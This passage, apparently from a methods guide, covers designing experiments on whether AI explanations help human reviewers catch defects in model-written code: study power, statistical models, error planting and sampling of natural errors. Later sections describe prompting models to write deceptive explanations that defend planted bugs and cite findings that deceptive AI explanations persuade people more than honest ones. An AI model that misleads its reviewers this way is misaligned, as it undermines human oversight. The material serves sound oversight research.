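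Radiologists often extend the crossed design by having every reader judge every scan in both conditions. To limit how much readers remember, researchers randomize the order and often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014). Repeating cases is risky for code, because a programmer who has spent 50 minutes finding out why a patch corrupts records may well remember it a month later.

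The counterbalanced design, as Judd and colleagues call it, is a better option for patches. The researcher splits the patches into sets A and B. Half of the reviewers see set A with explanations and set B without, and the other half see the reverse. Every reviewer and every patch is then in both conditions, but no reviewer sees the same patch twice.

The table compares five designs that take the same amount of reviewer time. In each, 40 reviewers judge eight defective patches apiece, which gives 160 judgments of defects per condition. Each reviewer also judges eight sound patches, for a total of about 13 hours of work. The calculation assumes that catch rates have a standard deviation of about 25 points across defects and 15 across reviewers, and that the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across defects and 10 across reviewers.

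| Each reviewer works in | Each defect appears in | Distinct defects | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | One condition | 40 | 30% |
| Both conditions | One condition | 40 | 36% |
| One condition | Both conditions | 40 | 61% |
| Both conditions | Both conditions | 40 | 85% |
| Both conditions | Both conditions | 8 | 58% |

Using each defect in both conditions increases power far more than using each reviewer in both, because the defects are assumed to vary more than the reviewers. Judd and colleagues recommend that if only one of the two can appear in both conditions, it should usually be the one that varies more. A researcher who worries about carry-over can therefore keep each reviewer in one condition, use the same defects in both, and recover the lost power by adding reviewers.

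The last two rows differ only in the number of distinct defects. So that no reviewer has to judge all 40, the researcher can divide them into five blocks of eight and give each block to eight reviewers. Judd and colleagues illustrate the choice with 30 participants who give 15 responses each. The study needs 15 items if everyone responds to the same ones, 45 if three groups of ten people each get a different block, and 450 if everyone gets their own items. The last design has the most power, but serious model errors are too scarce for most teams to collect 450 of them, so blocks are a sensible compromise.

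### A model with two kinds of random variation

The analysis has to match the design. For catch rates, the standard tool is mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a rejection, the logarithm of the chance of rejecting divided by the chance of accepting. For reviewer i and wrong output j,

log-odds of rejection = b₀ + b₁x + (rᵢ + sᵢx) + (eⱼ + gⱼx)

where x is +½ with an explanation and −½ without. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of explanations for a typical reviewer and error, and it is the number the study is after. The term rᵢ is the reviewer's general tendency to reject wrong outputs, and sᵢ is how much more or less than average explanations help that person. The terms eⱼ and gⱼ do the same for the error: how easy it is to catch, and how much its own explanation helps. The model treats these four terms as random draws and estimates how widely they spread, which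 is what allows a conclusion about reviewers and errors outside the study.

In the statistical language R, the whole model takes one line:

`glmer(reject ~ x + (x | reviewer) + (x | error), family = binomial)`

The output is in log-odds, which are less intuitive than percentages. If catch rates did not vary between reviewers or errors, a rise from 30% to 45% would be an increase of 0.65 in the log-odds. When they do vary, the coefficient for a typical reviewer and error is usually larger than the overall percentages imply, so it is best to convert the results back into average catch rates before reporting them.

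The same model can include the sound patches, with an extra variable for whether a patch is defective. In the example, explanations raise the log-odds of rejection by 0.36 for sound patches and by 0.65 for defective ones. The difference of 0.29 reflects better discrimination, much like a rise in d′, and its confidence interval in this model accounts for both kinds of clustering.

One common mistake is to include reviewers as a source of variation but not errors. Judd and colleagues found published analyses that in effect treated shared items as separate for each participant, which risks many false positives. Another common mistake is to delete terms from a complicated model until the software can fit it to a small dataset. Judd and colleagues accept some simplification, starting with complex interactions that can reasonably be expected not to exist. Deleting gⱼ is much harder to justify,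 because it assumes that every explanation is equally helpful.

### What radiologists do

Radiology has dealt with this problem for decades using multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis. According to Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, its purpose is to account for variation and correlation among both readers and cases, so that the results apply to both populations. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (2023) gives the usual study size as 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones.

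The most widely used approach is the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which works with a summary score for each reviewer in each condition, typically the AUC. In outline, the researcher calculates every reviewer's AUC with and without explanations and measures how much the gain varies between reviewers. They then estimate how much the AUCs depend on the particular patches, for example by leaving out one patch at a time and recalculating. Because all reviewers saw the same patches, a set that happens to suit the explanations will raise everyone's gain. The method estimates this shared variation from the correlations between reviewers' scores and includes it in the uncertainty of the average gain.

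Hillis and Schartz show how much variation among readers and among patients adds to the size of a study. Using an earlier study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta in two kinds of MRI display, they calculated how many patients a new study would need to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power. With five readers, it would need 213 patients if the result was to apply to other readers and other patients, 166 if it had to hold only for those patients, and 126 if it had to hold only for those five readers. With three readers, even 2,000 patients were not enough for the result to apply to both other readers and other patients. More patients therefore can't always make up for too few readers, and Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers and preferably more.

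They also compared two designs that gave the same power. Eight readers who each judged 134 patients in both conditions made 2,144 readings in total, while 20 readers, ten per condition, who each judged 135 patients made 2,700.

In a study of explanations, the outcome determines which of the two methods to use. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for the AUC and mixed models for the rates based on yes-or-no decisions. When one output can contain several errors, the calculations need a further adjustment. *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies* (2011) provides one for scans with more than one finding.

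### One failure per person

All of these designs show each reviewer several errors, which may change the behavior under study. A reviewer who has found three errors in a morning knows that the model makes them, whereas in ordinary use a reviewer may go for days without seeing one. An alternative is to give each reviewer a long run of outputs that are all correct except one, and to record only whether the reviewer notices the error.

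Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman used this approach in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Their participants spent 30 minutes in a flight simulator in which an automated system failed once. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watching task. In the group with three tasks and the group with the simple task, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. The timing of the error therefore matters for at least some tasks, so a study of explanations should place it at the same points in every group it compares.

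Each person judges only one defective patch, so the judgments of errors don't cluster by reviewer and the basic formula applies. The study needs 160 people per group. If each of them reviews 20 patches at 50 minutes each, that takes about 2,700 hours per group, ten times as long as when half of the patches are defective. The 19 sound patches per person also provide about 3,000 judgments per group for estimating false alarms.

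The results are still clustered by error. Showing one convincing defect to all 320 people would precisely estimate how explanations affect that defect alone. With 20 defects, each shown to eight people per group, the full clustering problem returns, although using the same defects in both groups again removes part of it. The design also can't measure any individual's catch rate, because each person sees only one error.

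Single-failure studies are most useful as a check on a larger study with many errors. If explanations help when errors are frequent but the estimated benefit vanishes when each person sees only one, reviewers in the larger study may have been relying on knowing that errors were common. The check needs enough people to distinguish the two estimates, which takes a larger sample than detecting either benefit alone. The same is true of testing whether benefits carry over to natural errors.

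### When reviewers miss nothing

If reviewers with explanations catch all 40 defects in a study, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate is almost certainly higher. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed the same problem in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, where the example was surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They recommended the "rule of three": if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

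The rule gives the highest miss rate at which a perfect score is still plausible. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n judgments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If reviewers catch all 40 defects in a study, the upper limit on their miss rate is 7.5%. To show that they miss fewer than 1% of defects, a study would need 300 judgments of defects with no misses. If 1% of patches are defective and the study uses unselected patches, reviewers would have to check 30,000 of them, which would take 25,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that judgments are independent. If eight reviewers all catch the same five defects, that gives 40 catches, but the miss rate for defects in general could be much higher than 7.5% because all five may have been easy.

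### Simulating the study before running it

Existing tools cover the common designs. Judd and colleagues offer a web application that calculates power for studies with two sources of variation, and Hillis and Schartz offer a free program for reader studies. *MRMCsamplesize*, an R package, works without pilot data and accepts the catch rate as the outcome, but it assumes that every reader judges every case in both conditions. Real studies rarely fit such assumptions exactly, because some reviewers drop out, some blocks contain fewer defects than others, and the analysis may use a model that no formula covers.

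Simulation handles all of this. The researcher writes a short program that invents data for the planned study and analyzes them as if they were real:

1. Choose the average catch rates with and without explanations, and how widely catch rates and gains vary across reviewers and across errors.
2. Draw a set of imaginary reviewers and errors from those distributions, and assign them to conditions as the design prescribes.
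3. Calculate the probability that each reviewer rejects each error they see, and draw a random yes or no with that probability.
4. Remove some of the data to imitate dropouts, then run the planned analysis and note whether it finds a significant effect.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of runs with a significant effect is the power.

With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 points. The researcher should then set the true average effect to zero, let the gain vary around zero from error to error, and rerun the simulations. About 5% of the runs should now be significant. If 15% are, the analysis is producing too many false positives, most likely because it leaves out a source of variation or there are too few errors for the method to work properly.

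Recchia and colleagues used simulation to estimate that 106 participants would give their main experiment 90% power to detect a difference between the two groups of four correct answers out of 48, using a t-test. The model answered only 12 of the 48 questions wrongly, so power for the total number of correct answers is a poor guide to power for catching errors. To estimate the latter, a simulation would have to generate the 12 wrong answers separately and let them vary in difficulty and in how much the assistance helped.

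The most uncertain inputs are usually the spreads in step 1. Estimates from a pilot with ten reviewers and 20 errors can easily be off by half, so it's worth running the simulation with a low, a middle and a high value for each spread. In the counterbalanced design with 40 reviewers and 40 defects, power is about 85% if the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across defects, but about 65% if the standard deviation is 30 points. With the larger spread, doubling the reviewers to 80 would raise power to about 76%. Doubling the defects to 80 instead would raise it about as much without adding reviewing time, provided the 40 reviewers make the same number of judgments as before.

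## Planting errors in model outputs

If 1 in 100 patches has a defect, a study would need about 4,000 unselected patches to include 40 distinct defects, and someone would first have to find them. Researchers can instead put a defect into each of 40 working patches. They then know where every defect is and have a correct version of each patch for comparison. The drawback is that the defects are artificial, and the model that wrote the patches produced no explanation for them because it didn't introduce them.

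### From software testing to peer review

Long before language models existed, software engineers planted errors in programs to estimate how many bugs the programs contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and compares it to the methods biologists use to count fish. If someone plants t errors, and a tester who doesn't know about them finds s errors, c of which are planted, then the estimated total is s × t / c. In one of the report's examples, a program has 80 bugs of its own and 20 planted ones. The tester finds 25 errors, 6 of them planted, so the estimated total is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83. Subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves 63 original bugs, 17 too few. If the tester had found 5 planted errors among the 25, the estimate would have been exactly right.

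The formula assumes that planted and original errors are equally easy to find, which the report acknowledges may be false. If the planted errors are easier to find, c is too large and the program seems to have fewer errors than it does.

Medical editors later used planted errors to test people instead of programs. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 peer reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. According to the BMJ, nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three altered papers to 607 reviewers, who found about three of the nine major errors in each.

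Such counts can understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer may stop listing errors after finding a fatal one. Trisha Greenhalgh, who reviewed the paper with eight weaknesses without knowing it was part of an experiment, recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to supply more, but the editors never asked. Stopping early can't explain all the misses, though. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did, and they had presumably not stopped at a fatal flaw. A study of explanations can avoid confusing missed errors with unlisted ones by planting only one error in each output.

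### Deciding which errors to plant

The procedure starts with a list of real mistakes the model has made. For a coding model, good sources include bug reports, reverted patches and incident reviews. For each mistake, the researcher records its type (such as a loop that stops one item early), how much damage it did and what it took to reveal it. If 30% of the recorded mistakes are boundary errors, then 12 out of 40 planted errors should be boundary errors too. Rare but severe types may deserve more than their share, as long as the researcher reports catch rates by type so readers can reweight them.

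A log of past mistakes contains only those that somebody noticed, so it misses the best-hidden ones, which are probably the ones reviewers most need help catching. It helps to record how each mistake was found, because one that surfaced after months of use is a better template for a hidden error than one a colleague spotted at once. Inventing errors without a log is quicker, but the set will reflect what its makers consider a typical bug.

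### Experts, contractors or a model

Somebody then has to insert the errors, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tried several ways of doing it. They published five datasets of correct and flawed solutions for research on oversight, and an extended version of the paper (2025) describes how they made them. Three of the datasets contain planted errors:

- For science questions at graduate level, GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer, and experts, most of whom had PhDs, tried to make the error harder to see. Their instructions were that a non-expert should fall for it even with time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted 33 as they were.
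- For questions that require a theorem from mathematics, science or finance, GPT-4 put an error into a correct solution with numbered steps. The researchers reviewed and revised the results by hand. They started with 187 solutions and kept 95, dropping cases where the original was faulty or too brief to check, or where GPT-4 had not produced a reasonable error.
- For programming problems, GPT-4 added a subtle bug to a correct program that a person had written. The researchers kept a program only if it failed the problem's test cases, and then selected 325 whose bug GPT-4 had failed to notice when asked to look for one.

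Experts can write subtle errors that still matter, but they work slowly, are expensive, and can make the errors too ingenious. In 19 of the science questions, the researchers changed the answer options, most often because the experts couldn't build a good enough deceptive argument for any of the existing ones. These errors are a good test of whether reviewers can resist deliberate deception, which is different from noticing a careless mistake.

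Contractors cost less and can supply more errors, as they did when McAleese and colleagues had them insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Contractors paid per bug have a reason to repeat whatever worked the first time. Spreading the work over many people and limiting how many errors of one type each person can submit reduces this repetition.

Using a model to plant errors is the fastest option, but it needs the most checking. The instructions should ask for one subtle error and no other changes. Even then, the model may keep producing the same few kinds of bugs. If the same model later writes the explanations, it may also recognize the errors as its own or have a blind spot for them, so it's safer to use a different model for each task.

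For most teams, the best compromise is the mixed approach used in the science dataset, where a model writes the drafts and experts revise them. The experts changed five drafts out of six, so this approach still requires a lot of expert work.

### Checking that the output is wrong

An edit doesn't always make the final answer wrong. Four of the 95 altered theorem solutions still reached the correct answer despite significant calculation mistakes. A reviewer who accepted one of these solutions would have been right about the answer but wrong about the reasoning, so researchers have to specify which one reviewers are judging.

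For code, the check on a planted error is a test that the original patch passes and the altered one fails. The altered patch should still pass the tests that reviewers can see, so that the defect stays hidden. Where no such test exists, a second expert or model can solve the task independently. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) had GPT-4.1 insert errors into solutions to school mathematics problems and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from a different company, to confirm that the errors led to wrong answers.

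The outputs without planted errors need checking too. In Shen and colleagues' pool, 18.6% of patches failed stricter tests. If 40 supposedly sound patches came from a similar pool, about seven might be defective, and a reviewer who correctly rejected those seven would be scored as raising seven false alarms.

Whoever plants an error should describe it at the same time. When GPT-4 altered the theorem solutions, it had to report what it had changed, at which step, what wrong answer resulted and how the error affected the solution. For a patch, the description should identify the faulty lines and give an input on which the program fails. Recchia and colleagues used these descriptions to test whether AI models could identify the right error, with another model judging whether each answer matched the description. They had no record of each bug in the programs, so there they could only score whether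 a model classified the code as correct or flawed.

Describing errors after the fact is much harder, as the two datasets without planted errors show. One contains GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, and 80% of the answers are wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, yet for 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the official answer. In the other dataset, specialists marked every sentence of arguments that models had written about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Of the 2,383 sentences about surgery, both reviewers found fault with 598 and only one found fault with another 479. Reviewers have less to disagree about when an error is planted, because someone knows what the text said before the change.

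### Traces of editing, difficulty and mixing

Planting a defect can leave traces in the output, such as a comment that still describes the old behavior or a new line that follows a different naming style. Reviewers who notice these traces will catch planted defects for a reason that doesn't apply to natural ones. Suppose explanations should raise the catch rate from 30% to 45%, but a fifth of the planted defects have traces and reviewers always catch those. The catch rate without explanations is then 44%, almost as high as the 45% that explanations should produce. With explanations it is 56%, so the measured gain is 12 points instead of 15.

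One way to test whether editing leaves traces is to ask people who won't take part in the main study which model-written patches someone has edited. A correct guess about a defective patch is weak evidence of traces, because the person may have found the defect. The set should therefore include sham edits, harmless changes of about the same size that the same editor makes to sound patches. If people can tell sham-edited patches from untouched ones, the editing leaves traces. The sham-edited patches can also serve as sound patches in the main study, which makes signs of editing a less useful clue to which patches are defective.

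A pilot then shows whether the errors are too easy or too hard. A defect that everyone catches, or that nobody catches with or without an explanation, can't show whether explanations help. Pilots are usually too small to identify more than the extreme cases, and they can get even those wrong. Five reviewers will all miss a defect with a true catch rate of 30% about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so discarding every defect that all five miss would lose many good ones. It's better to have an expert examine those defects and remove only the ones that no reviewer could reasonably find. The pilot reviewers should work without explanations, because choosing the defects for which explanations helped most would bias the study in favor of explanations.

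Finally, the researcher mixes the altered outputs with untouched ones in random order. The proportion of altered outputs affects how reviewers behave, so the researcher needs to choose it deliberately. Each altered patch has a correct original, so half of the reviewers can see the altered version and half the original. No reviewer should see both. Length, topic and coding style then can't explain why reviewers reject one version more often than the other.

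What reviewers know about the study may also affect how they review. Godlee and colleagues did not tell one group that the altered paper was part of an experiment, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they reported. More specific information may have a larger effect. Partway through the medical work for *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The one clinician who reviewed all the questions agreed with the model 69% of the time before the announcement and 58% after it. The other clinicians, who had split the questions between them, showed no change. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

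Researchers can reasonably tell participants that some outputs may contain mistakes, without saying how many or where they came from. If researchers mislead participants, they should tell them the truth afterwards. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants believed that all answers and explanations came from an AI, although people had written some of them. The researchers explained this at the end and asked participants to confirm their consent. When a study runs inside a development team, somebody also has to make sure no planted defect reaches the released product.

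### Silent defects in six programming tasks

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues, planted defects in a coding agent's code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a blatant defect in two. Code with a silent defect passed the available checks, while code with a blatant defect failed them and came with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

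They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Build class rosters from check-ins | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
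| Order the requests on a waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

All six defects are small slips in short functions, yet the easiest was about nine times as likely to be resolved as the hardest. The pilot, with six participants, had not revealed this difference. If each participant saw two of the six silent defects, as in the main study, only about two people tried each one. The machine and waitlist tasks had fairly similar results and nearly the same defect, which fits the idea that the type of error matters, but with a dozen people per task the similarity could be a coincidence.

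Participants seldom knew when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects (79%) they failed to resolve. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

The researchers also identified where the checking failed in each of the 43 failures. In 6, the participant ran only the required checks. In 23, they checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 5, they tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there. In another 5, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't understand it, and in the last 4, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. A study that asked people only to accept or reject the code would probably have counted those last 4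 as catches.

The refund defect shows why general checks often fail. A participant can find it only by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member and noticing that the total isn't zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge doesn't reveal it.

Feedback made some participants suspicious. After seeing that one of the first three solutions had failed, one participant thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Most studies of explanations should withhold such feedback until the end.

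*Looks Fine to Me* tests oversight but doesn't test whether explanations help, because everyone worked with the same agent and no group received a rationale or critique that another group lacked. Its tasks could be used for such a test, and the failures suggest where an explanation might help. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task, so a critique that named an untested requirement could have made a difference. The researcher would have to decide who writes the critique.

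### Where the explanation comes from

A natural error and its explanation usually come from the same mistaken assumption. If a model treats two classes as overlapping when one ends as the other begins, it will write code that merges them and may then explain that the code correctly merges overlapping classes. When a researcher plants the same defect by changing "<" to "<=", the defect doesn't come from an assumption the model made. Keeping the model's original explanation is simplest but usually a bad choice, because it may state that back-to-back classes stay separate, and a reviewer can then catch the defect just by comparing the explanation with the code.

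A researcher can also give the altered patch to a model and ask for an explanation, but the explanation may reveal the defect. Tsui compared how models respond to an error in the user's message and to the same error in their own answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning reached the correct answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own answer. A researcher might therefore present the patch as the model's own work, so that the explanation is less likely to reveal the defect.

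This is unlikely to be enough with newer models. In the same tests, reasoning models corrected the error about equally often in both positions. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap between positions, so a small change in how the researcher asks for the explanation could determine whether it reveals the error.

Models are much worse at noticing their natural errors than planted ones. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. One reasoning model got the right answer on 89% of school mathematics problems where the user's message contained a planted error. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to worry about.

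It could greatly inflate the benefit a study measures. Suppose that the explaining model exposes 60% of planted defects and 10% of natural ones, that reviewers reject every patch whose defect it exposes, and that they catch 30% of the other defects, the same rate as without explanations. With explanations, they would catch 72% of the planted defects but only 37% of the natural ones. The study would report a gain of 42 percentage points, while the gain in ordinary use would be 7.

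Whether this is a flaw depends on what the explanation is supposed to represent. If a company plans to have a second model criticize patches written by the first, then asking a fresh model to review an altered patch roughly matches that use, and its comments are meant to expose defects. Planted defects may still be easier for it to find than natural ones. But if the explanation is supposed to be the first model's account of its own work, a fresh model's comments are not a valid substitute.

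The opposite approach is to ask for an explanation that defends the error. For the overlapping classes, it might claim that treating adjacent bookings as one block prevents double booking. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones in an experiment where 1,192 people judged news headlines. GPT-3 produced the explanations by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because", so it could argue for either verdict on any headline. A programmer who can run the code may be harder to fool than people reading a headline, who have little to check it against.

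When a model is told to defend a wrong answer, its explanation represents what a reviewer would see from a model trying to mislead them, or from a debater assigned the wrong side. This makes it the right kind of explanation for studying the harm explanations can do. It is probably too persuasive to represent ordinary mistakes, because a model that has made an honest error has not been told to hide it and may mention its doubts.

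*FindTheFlaws* contains a compromise between these two approaches. The researchers kept only the 325 bugs that GPT-4 missed when it looked for them, so they could use its sincere but mistaken assessments as arguments that the programs worked. They asked leading questions only when they needed an argument that a program didn't work, and if that failed, they told GPT-4 to imagine a manipulative programmer. The sincere assessments represent the case where a second model reviews the code honestly and misses the bug, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because the researchers removed every bug that GPT-4 found.

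An explanation can also support the right verdict for bad reasons. In the dataset, annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct conclusion about a program.

The closest imitation of a natural mistake is to plant the error in the model's reasoning and regenerate everything after it:

1. Cut the model's reasoning just before the point where the mistake should occur.
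2. Insert the false step, for instance that classes sharing a boundary count as overlapping.
3. Let the model continue from there and produce both the patch and its explanation.
4. Keep the result only if the patch has the intended defect and no other.

Many errors planted in a model's reasoning will not reach its final answer. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes three cases in which researchers inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning. In the first, the model accepted the claim, added further false claims and carried the mistake through to its final answer. In the second, it accepted the claim but dropped it after a few steps, and in the third it rejected the claim immediately. Only the first outcome gives researchers a usable error. Discarding the others selects for mistakes that the model fails to detect, but natural errors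 that reach the final output have gone through much the same selection.

Regenerating a patch from edited reasoning requires a model whose reasoning the researcher can read and edit. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out several leading commercial models because their interfaces returned only summaries of the reasoning. The new patch may also differ from the original in many places, so the two no longer form a pair that differs only in the defect. Researchers can partly address this by cutting the reasoning at the same point, inserting a true step of similar length and regenerating a sound patch for comparison.

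Whichever method the researcher chooses, the sound and defective patches need explanations produced by the same process. If the defective patches come with defenses the model was told to write and the sound ones with its original notes, reviewers may learn to recognize the defenses by their tone. For a study of rationales, regenerated explanations are the best primary condition, with requested defenses as a separate condition if the budget allows. The two results should not be pooled, because a rationale that helps reviewers when the model is honestly mistaken could still make them miss more defects when the model is deceptive.

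## Over-sampling the model's own errors

Unlike a planted error, a natural one comes with the model's own explanation. If the team has logged the model's rationale or action trace, a study can show reviewers what they would have seen at the time. The main difficulty is collecting enough natural errors without ending up with an unrepresentative sample.

Studies of radiologists face the same problem. At a typical screening rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a study with 250 cancers would need about 50,000 unselected mammograms. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, instead gave 17 readers 500 cases, half of them malignant. The ultrasound study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used all 129 eligible malignant lesions from 2015 to 2020 and a random draw of 129 benign ones. Taking every error from a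 fixed period is good practice because it keeps researchers from choosing which ones to include. But the ultrasound study excluded lesions under 5 mm, so it provides no evidence about those. Similarly, a set of patches limited to defects that are easy to reproduce would provide no evidence about the others.

Enrichment can also change how people review. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists caught 61% of a set of cancers in routine screening and 81% in a study where half the cases were cancers. Even if reviewers behaved as usual, the result would still depend on which errors the sample included.

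### Where to find natural errors

The easiest errors to collect are in outputs already shown to be wrong, such as patches that failed a stricter set of tests. Shen and colleagues got their 55 wrong patches this way. The sample then leaves out any errors the check could not detect. If no test covers permissions, the sample will contain no patches that let the wrong user delete a file.

A researcher can also look for errors in cases where the model is unsure. To find these cases, the researcher can prompt the model for a confidence rating, or run it many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This misses confident errors. If the model misreads a requirement the same way on every run, its answers will match, and its explanation will probably express no doubt.

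Comparing patches from different models can find some of a model's errors. Several models write a patch for the same issue, and the researcher runs all the patches on many generated inputs. If two patches give different results where only one can be right, at least one patch is defective. This method misses errors that all the models share. For example, if an issue asks for overlapping class times to be merged and every model also merges back-to-back classes, the patches won't disagree about those classes.

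A critic model can also check every output and flag possible faults. This can uncover errors that people missed. For example, OpenAI's critics found errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But the sample leaves out errors the critic doesn't detect. This is a serious problem when the same critic's comments are the explanation under test, because the sample then contains only defects that the critic can explain. The FDA recommends against enriching a study with cases chosen by the performance of the device under test. For patches, that means at least using a different critic to select them, although two critics built on similar models may detect much the same errors.

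Finally, some errors come to light later, through bug reports, reverted patches and outages. The equivalent in radiology is an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative mammogram. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, collected the earlier mammograms of 429 consecutive women with such cancers. Two radiologists sorted the mammograms into false negatives, cases with minimal signs, and true negatives.

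Later software failures need the same sorting, because a patch that broke when another team changed a database six months later may have been sound when the reviewer saw it. The sample also leaves out defects whose damage nobody traces and recent defects that haven't had time to cause trouble. Waiting would add more failures to the sample, but the team may have replaced the model by then.

Each method misses different errors, so it makes sense to combine several and record how each error was found. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* did this for 2,052 breast screening examinations in the UK. Screening had detected a cancer in 1,049 of them, 241 came before an interval cancer, and 762 came before a cancer that a later screening detected. A researcher could use similar labels for patches to check whether explanations help with defects that reviewers once caught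 but not with those that a failure revealed.

### Errors that people found are easier to find

A team's log of defects caught in review is a tempting source, because the defects are natural and already described. But a defect that 60% of reviewers would catch is six times as likely to be in the log as one that 10% would catch. If one reviewer looked at each patch, the average catch rate for the defects in the log is

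μ + σ² / μ

where μ is the average catch rate for all defects and σ is its standard deviation across defects. In the example, μ is 30%, and the sample size calculations assumed a σ of about 25 points. The defects in the log then have an average catch rate of 0.30 + 0.0625 / 0.30, or about 51%. The defects that reviewers missed average only 21%.

A study that takes its defects from this log would therefore find that reviewers without explanations catch about half of them, when the true figure is 30%. The effect on the measured benefit of explanations is harder to predict. The study will underestimate the benefit if explanations mostly reveal well-hidden defects, because it contains few of those, and overestimate it if they mostly give reviewers the confidence to reject something that already looked odd.

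Statistics can't fully correct this, because nobody knows how likely each logged defect was to be found. Selection by confidence, disagreement or critic flags is easier to correct, since the researcher applies the rule to every output and knows which ones it excluded.

### How a flagged sample exaggerates the benefit

Suppose a critic model reads 10,000 patches, 100 of which are defective, and flags 1,000. The flagged patches include 60 of the defective ones. Suppose also that explanations help only with those 60.

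| | Flagged | Not flagged | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Defective patches | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Error prevalence | 6% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Catch rate without explanations | 35% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Catch rate with explanations | 60% | 22.5% | 45% |
| Gain in percentage points | 25 | 0 | 15 |

Sampling only flagged patches raises the prevalence from 1% to 6%, so finding a given number of defects takes a sixth of the work. But the study will report a gain of 25 points when the true gain is 15. Adding more flagged patches would make the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

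A split this sharp is extreme, but it could occur if the explanations are critiques, because a critic can only usefully tell the reviewer about defects it notices. Pinsky and Gallas (2011), in *Enriched designs for assessing discriminatory performance*, analyzed a similar design in medicine, in which an earlier test determines which patients enter a study of a new one, and showed that the bias depends on how strongly the two tests' scores correlate. If the critic's flags were unrelated to both the difficulty of a defect and the usefulness of its explanation, using the flagged sample would not bias the result.

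The measured false-alarm rate can be biased in the same way, because a sound patch that a critic flags probably looks odd to people too. If reviewers reject 14% of the flagged sound patches and 4% of the others, the overall false-alarm rate is about 5%, but a study of flagged patches alone would report 14%.

### Sampling both groups and weighting the results

To correct the bias, the researcher samples from both groups at known rates and then undoes the difference in the analysis. This is called stratified sampling with inverse-probability weights. With a pool of 100,000 patches in the same proportions as above, it works like this:

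1. Draw one in six of the 10,000 flagged patches and one in twenty of the 90,000 others at random. That gives about 1,667 flagged patches and 4,500 unflagged ones.
2. Check all of them for defects. On average this finds 100 flagged defects and 20 unflagged ones.
3. Show reviewers the 120 defective patches, mixed with sound patches from both groups.
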